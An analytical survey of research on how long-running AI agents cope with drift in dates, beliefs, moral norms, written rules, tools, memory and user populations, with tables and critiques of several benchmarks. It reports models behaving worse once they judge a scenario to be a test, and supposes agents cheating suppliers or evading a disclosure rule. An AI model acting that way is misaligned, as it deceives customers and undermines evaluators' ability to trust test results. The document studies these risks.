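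A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, which would make an accelerated experiment too reassuring, but it may also behave worse. *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Gemini sometimes took undesired actions even after reasoning that a scenario was contrived, and that in some cases this reasoning made such actions more frequent. Gemini tended to treat the scenario as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. If an agent reaches that view halfway through a simulated year, perhaps because the date is later than it finds believable, it may start cheating suppliers. A researcher could easily mistake this for the effect of months of experience.

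No date is entirely safe for a simulation. In the discussion *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, a reader asked why evaluators couldn't replace the date in their tests with today's. An evaluator replied that they could not then repeat the test with later models, and that they set the date in the future. Another reader pointed out that newer models' training data will include events after any fixed date, which will reveal that the date is false. A future date avoids that problem for a while but risks the reaction that Gemini 3 had. The choice is harder for an accelerated run because its calendar moves faster than the real one, so a run that starts today takes place almost entirely in the future.

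### What a long diet of reading does to stated views

An agent that reads a great deal over months might change its opinions. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control and abortion, before and after a period of reading or research. The models either read up to 80,000 words of political and historical writing, half of it conservative and half progressive, or did web research on the same subjects. The researchers also gave them tasks in which choosing one tool over another implied a political stance, and another model judged which stance each choice reflected. The table shows the percentage of stated views and of tool choices that changed.

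| Model | Stated views after reading | Stated views after web research | Tool choices after reading | Tool choices after web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4 | 10.6 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0 | 9.5 | 25.6 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | 27.2 | 10.8 | 23.3 | 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

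Web research changed stated views less than reading did. Geng and colleagues explain that research agents mostly collect short excerpts and write summaries. An agent with persistent memory usually handles news the same way, so the research results are probably the better guide to ordinary use. But tool choices changed nearly as often after research as after reading. The tool-choice results matter more than the stated views because value drift shows in conduct. An experimenter who only asked GPT-5 about its opinions would have found almost no change.

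The percentages probably overstate the influence of the texts. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its stated views after reading, but its share of conservative answers rose by only 7.2 percentage points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones. Some answers must have moved against the text or changed for no particular reason. Geng and colleagues explain that the shift was larger after conservative texts because the models started out leaning progressive, so they had more room to move the other way.

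With conservative books, more answers changed as the reading grew from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, while progressive books had most of their effect early. A run that saves time by giving the agent only the first few chapters of a year's reading could therefore capture the effect of progressive books but miss most of the effect of conservative ones.

It is less clear what in the texts caused the changes. The researchers selected cases where Grok 4 changed its view 90% of the time after conservative texts. When they blanked out the 200 sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic, it still changed its view 90% of the time. They infer that the overall framing matters more than particular facts. However, the longest texts had 80,000 words, or about 4,000 sentences of ordinary length, so blanking out 200 would leave about 95% of the text in place.

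The model read whole books with a political point of view, but opposing influences might cancel for an agent that reads a mixture of news. The researchers asked their questions immediately after the reading, with the text still in the model's context, so they didn't test whether the new opinions would last into the next session. Without evidence that they last, the change in stated views doesn't yet count as value drift.

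Outside events may keep an agent from settling into a routine as well as change its opinions. *E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) simulates the work and private lives of ten people over 60 days. Each person has goals, plans and knowledge that change over time, and one component of the system generates outside events, such as a concert or a new scientific paper. In the full system, about 1–3% of actions in any week were exact repeats, compared with roughly 35–60% in the later weeks of most of the simpler simulations, in which a model wrote the days directly.

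The experiment doesn't support crediting outside events for the results of the 60-day run, because Gong and colleagues didn't repeat that run without them. Instead, they continued the simulation for 14 more days from day 60, once with every component and once with each of three components removed in turn. Without outside events, responses to those events fell to zero. In the examples they chose, a simulated person carried on with a project instead of responding to a new paper. They didn't measure how far events redirect activity.

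Removing other components had clearer effects. When the simulated people could not form new long-term goals, 30% of their time slots in the second week had no active project, compared with 1% in the full system. When the simulator no longer chose randomly between good and bad outcomes, exact repeats rose from 2% to 8%. This evidence is thin because each condition had only one continuation and the subjects were simulated people, not working AI agents. It suggests that an agent in a frozen world does not necessarily become repetitive, as long as it can find new goals and sometimes fails.

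### Public morality moves slowly

The norms around an agent include written rules, which someone decides on and can change overnight. They also include public morality, meaning what people generally accept, which nobody writes or revises on a particular date.

*ProgressGym* tries to turn historical change in moral norms into something a machine can learn from. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of historical text, dated from 1221 to 2022, and further trained two sizes of Llama 3 on the text of each century. The resulting 18 models stand in for people of nine different centuries. The researchers asked each model 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews, and condensed its answers into a vector of 19 numbers, φ. They measured how similar two models' values are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

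One of the framework's three challenges, PG-Follow, asks an AI to keep up with people's values as they change. At each century n the AI may question the model that represents people of that time, and its total score is

U = Σ ⟨φ(ŝₙ), φ(θₙ)⟩,

where ŝₙ is the model of the people, θₙ is the AI, and the brackets denote the similarity of their values. A second challenge, PG-Predict, rewards the AI for being close to the values of later centuries. In both, history takes the same course whatever the AI does. Only the third challenge, PG-Coevolve, lets the AI influence the people.

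An AI that never changed would do badly in PG-Follow, because the people it is meant to follow would change. Many drift experiments instead compare an agent with itself on the first day, so any change counts against it. The two standards agree in a frozen world, where there is nothing to follow, but they could differ over a real year. If an agent became more open about being an AI as its customers came to expect it, a researcher would have to decide whether the agent had drifted or kept up.

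ProgressGym moves a century at a time, which is far too coarse for an agent's working life. Suppose public values turned by 10 degrees in a century. An AI whose values stayed fixed would score 0.985 instead of 1. One year's share of that turn would lower the score by about 0.0000015, which no sample of questions could detect. An average over all moral values is therefore unsuitable for measuring change over a year. A single norm, such as whether customers think it rude to haggle with a machine, could move much faster.

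The historical models may also reflect more than what people believed at the time. Qiu and colleagues found that the prominence of religion in their texts peaked in the sixteenth century, during the Reformation, and dropped sharply after the seventeenth. That pattern reflects both what people believed and what printers printed and libraries kept, because the collection draws on different sources for different centuries. Every model also began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so the thirteenth-century model probably retains some modern assumptions.

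### Written rules change overnight

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and revise them from time to time. The business that runs an agent adds its own policies in the system prompt, and the law may add more rules. In machine learning terms, a revision to these rules is sudden real drift.

The rules also reach the agent by different routes. A developer's rules work mainly through training, so a new version takes full effect when a new model arrives. A business can change its policy by editing one line of the prompt. The agent's notes may contain a third version of the same rule, in the words the agent used when it last learned it.

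In a hypothetical shop like the one in Project Vend, the policy in March is to answer honestly if a customer asks whether the shopkeeper is an AI. In April a manager tells the agent that customers find it off-putting when it raises the subject unasked, and the agent writes in its notes: "Only mention being an AI if asked." In June the owner starts requiring the agent to identify itself as an AI in its first message to every new customer. If the agent keeps following its note, it will break the new rule many times a day.

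The agent still aims to follow the shop's policy and behaves as it did in March, but the policy has changed, so the agent now breaks it. Unlike Herd's example, in which a new belief changes what the agent does, this case involves a belief that should have changed and didn't. An evaluator who knew only the June policy would see an agent hiding from customers that it is an AI, and might well call that value drift.

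The breach would be easy to miss at first because the March and June versions differ only when the customer doesn't ask whether the agent is a robot. If every customer in a test asked, the agent would comply fully with both versions.

A new rule can also expose an earlier change in the agent. Suppose that by May the agent really had come to prefer that customers not know. Under the March policy it could act on that preference without breaking any rule, and its record would look perfect. Under the June policy its breaches would look just like those of the agent with the old note. But the agent with the old note would correct itself as soon as it accepted the new rule, while the agent with the preference might look for ways around it.

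Putting the June policy in the system prompt should help, but it may not be enough. *The Date You Didn't Set* cites earlier work finding that models follow system instructions only partially. An agent could still follow a note that seems to record a manager's more specific wishes instead of the general policy. Dating both texts would help the agent see which is newer, provided the dates are right. But some memory systems periodically rewrite old notes into summaries, and a summary made in August could carry an August date. The April instruction would then appear to be two months newer than the June policy that replaced it. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* found that the date on a document strongly swayed answers, so an agent trying to follow the latest rule might follow the old one.

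## How fast do tools change, and what happens to an agent that remembers the old ones?

An outdated note about a tool usually just makes an agent fail at its job, while one about a rule can make it break the rule. The tool failures are probably more common, because developers often revise tools and rarely tell an agent's owner.

### How quickly MCP servers change

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, measured how long MCP servers keep working and how much their tools change. They searched Smithery, a platform that hosts these servers, and found 1,869 repositories with servers that agents could reach over the internet. They tested each server once a week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Most failures were "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error" replies, which Liu and colleagues blame on updates that made parts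 of a server incompatible with one another.

The share of working servers fell by 20.7 percentage points between weeks 1 and 12, though the paper's introduction gives 20.7% as the share that were unavailable. More than a quarter of the servers didn't work in week 1, and nearly half didn't work in week 12. Many were probably unmaintained hobby projects, so a business that chose its tools carefully would see fewer failures. The fall amounts to a net loss of about 3% of the working servers each week. If that continued, half of them would be gone after 23 weeks, close to the half-year that an accelerated run might represent. An agent that relied on ten such servers would lose the first one after about three weeks on average.

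To see how working servers change, the researchers studied a different sample, made up of 515 servers from NPM, a public registry of software packages, with 9,273 versions between them. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of a server's original tools and deprecated another 22.1%, leaving fewer than half unchanged. These figures cover each server's whole history, and they can't be turned into a rate because the servers differ in age. But the Model Context Protocol dates from late 2024, so all of these changes happened in less than two years. The sample also excludes servers that the researchers could not get to run, so the true amount of change may be larger.

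Developers of these packages most often changed the description of an existing tool, and next most often added a new tool. They also often changed the descriptions of individual parameters (the fields that a caller fills in) and added many optional parameters. Overall, the servers gained tools and parameters, and their descriptions got longer.

An agent reads tool descriptions to choose its tools and decide how to fill in their fields. A conventional program never reads the description of a tool it calls, so a developer can reword the description without breaking any program and still change how agents use the tool.

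### Changed tools can hurt an agent with no memory

Liu and colleagues then tested how well agents work with changed tools. Real old versions were mostly unusable because the software they depended on had changed too. So the researchers took 123 working servers with 1,272 tools and had Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code as a developer might. It could make 11 kinds of edit, which the paper calls mutation operators. Four affect whole tools, four affect parameters and three affect only descriptions. In each round, Claude chose and applied one kind of edit, with instructions to keep the existing functions working, and another model generated tests for the result.

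Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with the servers after three and five rounds of edits. A typical task required four or five tool calls across several servers. The language model DeepSeek-Chat scored how well each attempt fulfilled the task, from 1 to 10.

GPT-5.4's average score fell from 7.23 with the original servers to 6.24 after five rounds, a drop of 13.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 7.22 to 6.18, or 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 started at nearly the same level but lost only about 5%. The weakest models barely changed. Qwen3.5-9B started at 3.38, which left little room to fall, and ended at 3.41.

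Some edits lowered the score much more than others. Adding a tool lowered it by about 0.96 points, adding one while also rewording related tools by 0.90, and rewording a tool's description by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, and replacing a tool or cutting unnecessary parameters raised it slightly. These figures are rough because when several edits affected the same task, the researchers divided the change in score equally among them.

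An agent loses more from an extra tool than from a missing one, partly because the benchmark moves a removed tool's essential function into another tool. Real developers sometimes remove a function altogether, so the small loss from removal in this experiment is little reassurance to someone whose agent depends on one of the deprecated 22.1%.

Errors increased mainly in planning and in interpreting results, each up by about 35%. Calls with invalid parameters and choices of the wrong tool did not become significantly more common. In one example, a user wanted a list of morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, the agent gave the ticket tool the two city names and received every train between the cities. The new description mentioned another tool that could look up station codes. The agent looked up one code for each city and searched only for trains between those two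 stations. Its score fell from perfect to 5. Every call worked, so no error message alerted the agent to the problem.

However, the 13.7% measures only how much harder the edited servers were for tasks that the researchers had built around the original ones. It doesn't measure adaptation, because the agents began each task afresh and had never seen the earlier version. Newer tools don't seem to be the problem either, since GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on 50 historical versions of real servers than on the current versions. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation of their result, but here the lower scores were on the older tools. Perhaps scores fall whenever the tools differ from the ones for which someone wrote the task, whether they are older or newer.

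The benchmark also leaves out the servers that change most. Liu and colleagues excluded servers that require an access key from an outside company so that anyone could run the benchmark, and they acknowledge that companies usually update those servers more often.

They also bundled their 123 servers into a package so that later researchers would face identical tools. ToolBench, a benchmark from 2023, shows why this precaution is useful. It had models call thousands of real web interfaces, but according to Liu and colleagues, the owners kept changing them or shutting them down, which made scores unstable. In 2024 other researchers introduced StableToolBench, which replaced the live interfaces with simulated ones. This was sensible for comparing models because it made results repeatable, but it removed the changes that an agent would meet in months of real use. MCPEvol-Bench restores some of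 that change while keeping it the same for every model.

### How a stored routine goes stale

Persistent memory adds another problem. Suppose that in March a shop's agent works out how to order cola from a wholesaler and writes in its notes: "To restock cola, call the order tool with quantity 240." In May the wholesaler updates its MCP server, and the quantity field now counts cases of 24 instead of single cans. In June the cola runs low and the agent searches its memory. The March note comes up first because it matches the task and has worked every time. The agent follows it and orders 240 cases, or 5,760 cans.

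The March note is now stale, but nothing in it shows that. The call succeeded because the wholesaler changed the field's meaning but kept its name. If the wholesaler had renamed the field, the call would have failed at once, and the agent could have read the new description and corrected its note. Instead, the agent may record another successful order, which makes the old routine look more reliable than before.

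The agent can usually also see the tool's current description. But as with the manager's April instruction about disclosure, it may follow its note because the note seems more specific.

Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, tested this mechanism in three simple simulated environments. In one, an imitation online store called WebShop, clicking "Buy Now" opened an advertising page with several buttons, only one of which completed the purchase. After the agents had built up memories of the store, the researchers changed the correct button, and later changed it again. The paper calls this semantic drift, although which button works matters more than what the words on the page mean. The table gives the percentage of successful purchases over 20 rounds with GPT-4o.

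| Kind of memory | Original store | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Retrieves past experiences | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager (refines stored actions using feedback) | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Generative Agents (draws general lessons from experience) | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| MemoryBank (lets old memories fade) | 85 | 20 | 20 |
| Voyager with GLOVE | 80 | 90 | 95 |

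Most of Voyager's fall from 85% to 0% was the loss of the advantage its memory had provided. The agent with no memory (first row) had to guess the button, and it succeeded in 3 rounds of 20 before the change and 1 of 20 after it. With a stale memory, Voyager did about as badly as that agent.

In another version of the store, stale memory was worse than none. The agent had to choose a product in a "warm color", which at first meant yellow and later meant red, while the instructions and pages stayed the same. Voyager's score fell from 98.8 to 75 after the change. The agent without memory, which had no reason to prefer yellow, went from 82.5 to 87.5. As with the order for 5,760 cans, the old routine still ran smoothly but produced the wrong result.

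Stale memories can also remain useful. In a driving game, Yin and Du weakened a car's engine twice. After the second change, agents that retrieved their past experiences still succeeded in 90% of rounds, compared with 55% for agents without memory. A weaker engine calls for only slightly different driving, so the old experiences still applied, unlike a remembered click on a button that has since moved.

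GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might give up sooner on a button that no longer works. But the experiment shows why an agent's own experience can mislead it, even when the agent recorded that experience accurately.

### Checking old memories costs something

Yin and Du propose GLOVE, an add-on that checks an agent's memories against what happens now. After each action, it compares the result with the stored results of the same action in the same situation. If enough results in a row are very unlikely given the stored ones, GLOVE repeats the action several times and replaces the old records with the new results. With GLOVE, Voyager recovered almost immediately.

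The number of repetitions depends on how noisy the world is. Let K be the number of possible outcomes, ε the largest acceptable total error in their estimated probabilities, and δ the acceptable risk of exceeding that error. According to Yin and Du's theorem, it is enough to repeat the action

α ≥ 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

times. If the outcome is certain, as with a button that either works or doesn't, a single try is enough. Now suppose that an order goes through on some days and fails on others, and the agent wants to know its success rate to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Then K = 2, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, and the formula gives 220 repetitions. That number is a worst-case guarantee, but no shop would place even a quarter as many test orders.

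Many actions are also unsafe to repeat. For these, GLOVE stops retrieving the doubtful memory and waits for similar situations to come up naturally. This slowed recovery in a test on a simulated frozen lake, where the agent must reach a goal without falling through holes. The agent recovered in episode 32 instead of 26 after one change, and in episode 54 instead of 45 after the next.

An obvious, simpler alternative is to overwrite each memory with the latest result. Yin and Du tried this on the same lake with the model Qwen3-30B. After the first change, moving down from one square led into a hole, and the agent recorded this. After the second change, the move was safe again and was part of the right route, but the agent's note kept it from trying the move, so it never got a newer result to replace the note. In 381 actions it never moved down from that square, and it failed all 20 episodes.

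Deleting the whole memory at regular intervals, as the near-optimal strategy for bandits does, avoids that trap. But it also discards notes that are still right, so the agent succeeded in only 5 of 20 episodes after the first change and 7 of 20 after the second, compared with 16 and 15 for GLOVE. This supports the earlier doubt about periodic forgetting for agents whose tools change one at a time, although the lake is a tiny world and a real agent's notes are much harder to match with situations.

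### Habits and missed changes

Agents can also form habits within a single session, before they write anything to persistent memory. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) borrows its design from a psychological test in which people have to discover the rule for sorting cards, which the experimenter then changes without telling them. Psychologists call it perseveration when someone keeps using the old rule.

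In the main experiment, the agent scheduled meetings with three groups of five tools. All fifteen tools did the same job, but only one group was reliable at any time. The reliable group changed after turn 15, and it could change again after turns 40 and 65. Tool names and descriptions stayed the same, and a failed call returned only a failure signal. At each of the two later points, the researchers continued the same session in three ways, one with no change, so they could compare the same agent with and without a change.

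They calculated the share of tool calls that went to the reliable group after each change, then multiplied the shares together to get a score. An agent that sent 80% of its calls to the right group after the first change and 50% after the second would score 0.4. A change at turn 40 lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by about 0.40 compared with the branch where nothing changed. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 lost about 0.20 when a new group became reliable, and almost nothing when a previously reliable group became reliable again.

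Both models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns of every change. MiMo usually kept calling a mixture of groups that it had used before, while individual DeepSeek sessions sent either nearly all of their calls to the reliable group or nearly none. The routine that the agent had chosen early in the session largely determined which of these happened.

MiMo's habit wastes calls, but it can help when the tools change. The researchers count a task as complete if at least one call reaches the reliable group, so an agent that always tries two or three groups can often finish its work without noticing the change. In a frozen run, the extra calls would seem to have no benefit, and a developer might well train the agent to stop making them.

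Some of this rigidity may come from missing instructions. The researchers prompted DeepSeek to keep track of which tools succeeded and to switch when one failed. In one sequence of changes, 9 of 16 sessions without the prompt had sent at most a fifth of their calls to the reliable group by the end. With the prompt, all 8 sessions sent most of their calls there. The prompt had no reliable effect on MiMo, though the researchers tried it in only three sessions. The study tested just two models, both open-weight, so its results are best taken as a demonstration that such habits exist.

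A failed call is at least a sign that something has changed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studies a harder situation, in which the only sign is that an agent's decisions start to earn lower rewards. The agent handles cases in a field such as finance or cybersecurity and picks one of four responses to each, from mild to strong. A hidden rule determines the best response from certain features of the case. Before each batch of cases, the agent may make up cases and see the reward for every response. At some point the rule changes without notice. One relevant feature is replaced by another, and the effect of a second feature is reversed.

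On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9, while the weakest of the eight models scored 8.1. Six models had learned enough before the change for their scores to fall after it. They dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the next batch, and by the end they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. When Wang and colleagues did not change the rule, the average score over the whole session was 6.2 points higher.

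The researchers also asked the agents to describe the rule shortly before the change and again at the end. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of the episodes the researchers could assess, and in 65.6% of those for GPT-6 Luna. Agents were better at noticing that a new feature mattered than that a familiar one now worked in reverse. In 17.7% of episodes they fully identified the replacement but missed the reversal, and in 4.1% they did the opposite. An agent in real use might similarly notice a new field in an order form more readily than a change in what an old field means.

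More exploration did not help by itself. When Wang and colleagues made the agents test more cases, the average number of different tests rose from 33.9 to 53.8, but scores fell by about two points. Within a given model, sessions in which the agent repeated its old tests after the change were more likely to end with a correct account of what had changed. This fits what happened on the frozen lake. An agent has to retry things that seem settled to discover that they are no longer true, and most of the models rarely did. GPT-6 Luna repeated fewer than one old test per session on average.

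By default, Wang and colleagues removed earlier cases from the agents' context so that the agents had to gather their own evidence. Leaving these cases in raised scores by 9.4 points on average. Only Qwen3.8-27B did worse, and the researchers suspect that it trusted the old cases after the rule had changed. A longer record helped most models even though part of it was outdated, so the problem of stale memory does not mean that agents should remember less.

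### Chains of versions

Most of these experiments change the world once or twice. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds longer sequences in three domains, with each version keeping the changes from the one before.

The first consists of command-line tasks. Xu and colleagues took 89 existing tasks and revised nearly all of them four times in succession. In one series, the goal is always to publish a small web page on a particular port, but the publishing method, the file's location, the permissions and the rules about which code branch to use change from version to version. Nearly half of the revised versions changed the form of a task's input or output.

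The second domain uses the real histories of 12 software projects, arranged into 50 chains of 5 to 15 steps. At each step the agent must add a feature or fix a bug without breaking what already worked. After each step the researchers install the project's official solution, whatever the agent did, so mistakes don't carry over into the next step.

The third domain covers people's preferences. The agent reads a long conversation with a simulated user, usually around 600 messages, and answers multiple-choice questions about what the user would want now. A user might enjoy strenuous hikes, avoid them after an injury, and later take up gentle walks. The user reveals these preferences indirectly, while asking for help with other things.

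Xu and colleagues report two scores. Step accuracy is the percentage of individual tasks or questions that an agent gets right. Chain accuracy measures success over a whole sequence, or chain. In the command-line and preference domains, a chain counts as a success only if the agent gets every part right. In the software domain, the score is the fraction of the chain that the agent completes before its first failure. The table gives averages over eight models, with and without EvoMem, the researchers' addition to an agent's memory.

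| Domain | Step accuracy | Step accuracy with EvoMem | Chain accuracy | Chain accuracy with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 43.6% | 46.0% | 21.5% | 27.6% |
| Software projects | 27.9% | 28.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| User preferences | 47.3% | 49.0% | 40.0% | 43.2% |

Without EvoMem, average step accuracy is 39.6%, and Xu and colleagues conclude that current agents struggle in changing environments. These tasks are clearly hard for the agents, but the average doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from change, because some tasks would be hard in any version.

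Chain accuracy has a similar weakness. A chain offers five chances to fail, so much of the drop from 43.6% to 21.5% would appear even if nothing connected the versions, and it isn't necessarily a failure to keep up with the changes. Success on one version of a command-line task tends to go with success on the others. If the versions were independent, each with a model's average success rate, the models would have completed only about 3% of the chains instead of 21.5%. Presumably, a model that can do a task at all can often cope with the revisions.

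The paper's most useful idea may be its diagnosis of how memory fails, which the researchers call state collapse. Many memory systems keep only the latest state of each fact. That works if the new fact replaces the old one everywhere. But suppose a wholesaler's New York branch moves to a new order form while its London branch keeps the old one. An agent that overwrites its note after an order in New York no longer knows how to order in London, or in New York if that branch goes back to the old form.

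EvoMem keeps the agent's usual memory and adds a history of changes to it, like the one programmers keep for their code. Whenever the agent revises or overwrites a memory, EvoMem records the time, the old and new content, the reason, a short summary and the evidence. It doesn't record an entry when the agent only adds a fact. Before acting, the agent retrieves relevant entries from both the history and its current notes.

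EvoMem keeps the history of old memories, while GLOVE deletes those it has found to be false. Deletion is safer for an agent that might mistake an old routine for a current one. Keeping the history is better if old conditions may return or still hold elsewhere, as long as the agent can tell which entries apply.

EvoMem's gains were small, at about 1.5 percentage points in step accuracy and 3.7 in chain accuracy. Results got worse for two models on the software steps and one on the preference questions. The largest gain was on command-line chains, but Terminus 2, the agent used for those tasks, has no persistent memory. Some of that gain may therefore come from simply remembering earlier versions, not from keeping a history of changes. The preference questions are a cleaner comparison because the agent there already had a memory system.

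Those questions also suggest that a better record helps so little because the agent usually has the facts but often fails to draw the right conclusion from them. When asked how a preference had changed over time, the agent had all the necessary evidence in its ordinary memory in 92.2% of cases, yet it answered only 46.6% of the questions correctly. With EvoMem, the figures rose to 96.6% and 51.7%.

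On the command line, EvoMem's advantage was 8.3 points in cases where the agent went on to use terms from the recorded changes, and 2.6 points where it didn't. The tasks in the two groups also differed, since agents without EvoMem scored 80.6% on the first group and 46.8% on the second, so the larger advantage doesn't show that agents benefit from acting on the history.

EvoArena's preference questions come closest to testing values, but the values belong to the simulated user. Correct answers don't show whether the agent's own view of what is acceptable has changed or stayed the same. EvoArena's other tests also measure competence, as do MCPEvol-Bench, GLOVE, the set-shifting test and AdaExploreBench. Only the set-shifting test includes something like a rule of conduct: a turn doesn't count as complete if the agent takes an action with real consequences when the user asked only for a draft.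 The researchers used that rule to judge task completion. They did not study whether an agent becomes more willing to break it after forty turns of tools that keep failing, which is the kind of change a study of value drift would look for.

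## How does the mix of users change?

An agent's users can change, just as its tools can. New people may arrive with different requests, or existing users may change because of how the agent treats them. Both happened in Project Vend, where new offices joined and some customers tired of pressing for discounts. Before a run starts, a researcher can schedule when a new office will join, but the customers' fatigue depends on what the agent does during the run. Changes that an agent causes itself are a separate subject.

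It's hard to tell whether an AI has changed its users, even when researchers question the same people twice. *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,192 users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in March 2026, 624 of whom answered again in September. The average rating these 624 gave their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and it fell three times as much among those aged 18 to 24. New users can't explain the drop, because the same people answered both times, but Anthropic found no evidence that changes in their use of Claude explained it either.

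### What usage studies have measured

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and had a language model label one message from each. Anthropic (2026) publishes similar figures for Claude in its Economic Index. The March edition compared a week in February 2026 with a sample from November 2025.

| Measure | Period | Start | End |
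|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT messages unrelated to work | June 2024 to June 2025 | 53% | 73% |
| ChatGPT messages about writing | July 2024 to July 2025 | 36% | 24% |
| ChatGPT messages seeking information | July 2024 to July 2025 | 14% | 24% |
| ChatGPT messages asking for technical help | July 2024 to July 2025 | 12% | 5% |
| ChatGPT users with typically masculine first names | First months after launch to June 2025 | about 80% | 48% |
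| Claude conversations for personal use | November 2025 to February 2026 | 35% | 42% |
| Claude conversations for coursework | November 2025 to February 2026 | 19% | 12% |

The split between work and other messages on ChatGPT shifted by a total variation distance of 0.20 in a year, the same as the shift in billing questions in the earlier invented example. Sorting messages by topic instead gives a distance of about 0.19. Work messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, so work's share fell.

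Trends differed between products. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that technical help declined because programmers moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT, and Anthropic found that coding moved from its chat website to its interface for developers. A coding agent would therefore have received more of these requests. ChatGPT grew disproportionately in countries with a GDP per person of $10,000 to $40,000, while the share of Claude use in the 20 countries that used it most rose from 45% to 48%, adjusted for population.

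The ChatGPT figures also exclude business and education plans, users who said they were under 18, people who weren't logged in and those who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users with typically feminine names now account for over half of use, but it too covers only consumer plans. OpenAI has since extended some of its series to June 2026. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* tracks users' main languages, and *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* tracks the share of messages from people aged 35 and over in 111 countries. The users of an agent that serves a single employer could change much faster, since a whole office can join in a day.

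### Calendar effects

Anthropic (2026) began sampling conversations continuously for its June edition, which makes changes within a single week visible. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, almost three-quarters as large as the change in ChatGPT's mix over a year. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

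Each earlier edition of the index used only seven days of data, too little to show how use changes over a school year. Anthropic attributes part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays, and part of the shift towards personal use to casual users who signed up from around February. An experimenter who treated the change from November to February as a steady trend would count the effect of a school holiday as part of that trend.

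### New people or new habits?

Chatterji and colleagues found that the falling share of work messages came mainly from changes within each cohort of people who signed up in the same period. Later cohorts used ChatGPT less for work, but the figures for the earliest cohort stayed close to those for all users. By contrast, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that individuals changed little over time. Most of the trends in the population came from the arrival of newer users with different habits.

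The two studies covered different products and mostly measured different things, so both may be right. A cohort's share of work messages can also change because some members leave the data, even if nobody changes how they use AI. For example, it falls if office workers move to their employer's business plan, which the ChatGPT data exclude.

New users and changes in existing users' habits affect an agent's persistent memory differently. If the agent keeps separate notes on each user, it starts with no notes on a new user, and only changes in a user's own habits can make that user's notes out of date. If it keeps one set of notes for everybody, new users can make them out of date too.

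### How a change of mix can look like a change in the agent

New users also seem to get worse results from the same system. Anthropic found that conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier. The gap was about 3 points for similar tasks, and about 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for the model, the type of use and the country. Claude judged which conversations succeeded. Experienced users may have learned to ask better questions, but Anthropic notes that disappointed users may have left, so the data would not include them.

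Suppose an agent gives bad advice in 2% of conversations with experienced users and 10% of conversations with newcomers. Its overall rate is

overall rate = (share of experienced users × their rate) + (share of newcomers × their rate).

If 80% of conversations are with experienced users, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%. If the company then advertises widely and newcomers grow to 60% of conversations, the overall rate rises to 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%, although the agent behaves as before with each group.

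Someone who saw only the overall rate might conclude that the agent had become careless. Calculating the rate separately for each group would show that neither group's rate had changed. The researcher could also reweight the results by applying the original 80/20 mix to the later group rates. Demographers do much the same to compare death rates in a country with many old people and one with many young people. The table shows four cases, starting with the original.

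| Case | Rate with experienced users | Rate with newcomers | Overall rate | Rate reweighted to 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix (80/20) | 2% | 10% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| New mix (40/60), same agent | 2% | 10% | 6.8% | 3.6% |
| New mix, agent better with both groups | 1.5% | 8% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| New mix, agent worse with newcomers | 2% | 15% | 9.8% | 4.6% |

In the third case the agent improves with everyone and still looks worse overall. The opposite error is more worrying for research on value drift. Suppose the mix moves from 40% experienced users and 60% newcomers back to 80% and 20%, while the agent's rate of bad advice rises from 2% to 4% with experienced users and from 10% to 18% with newcomers. The overall rate stays at 6.8%, so a researcher tracking only that rate would miss a large decline.

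Reweighting works only if the researcher can tell which group each user belongs to and the groups mean the same thing throughout. People who are new in January are experienced users by July, and the newcomers who arrive in July may differ from them. Anthropic reports that Claude's early adopters were highly technical, while its most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work. If newcomers' requests become harder for the agent, its rate with them could rise from 10% to 12% even if the agent hasn't changed.

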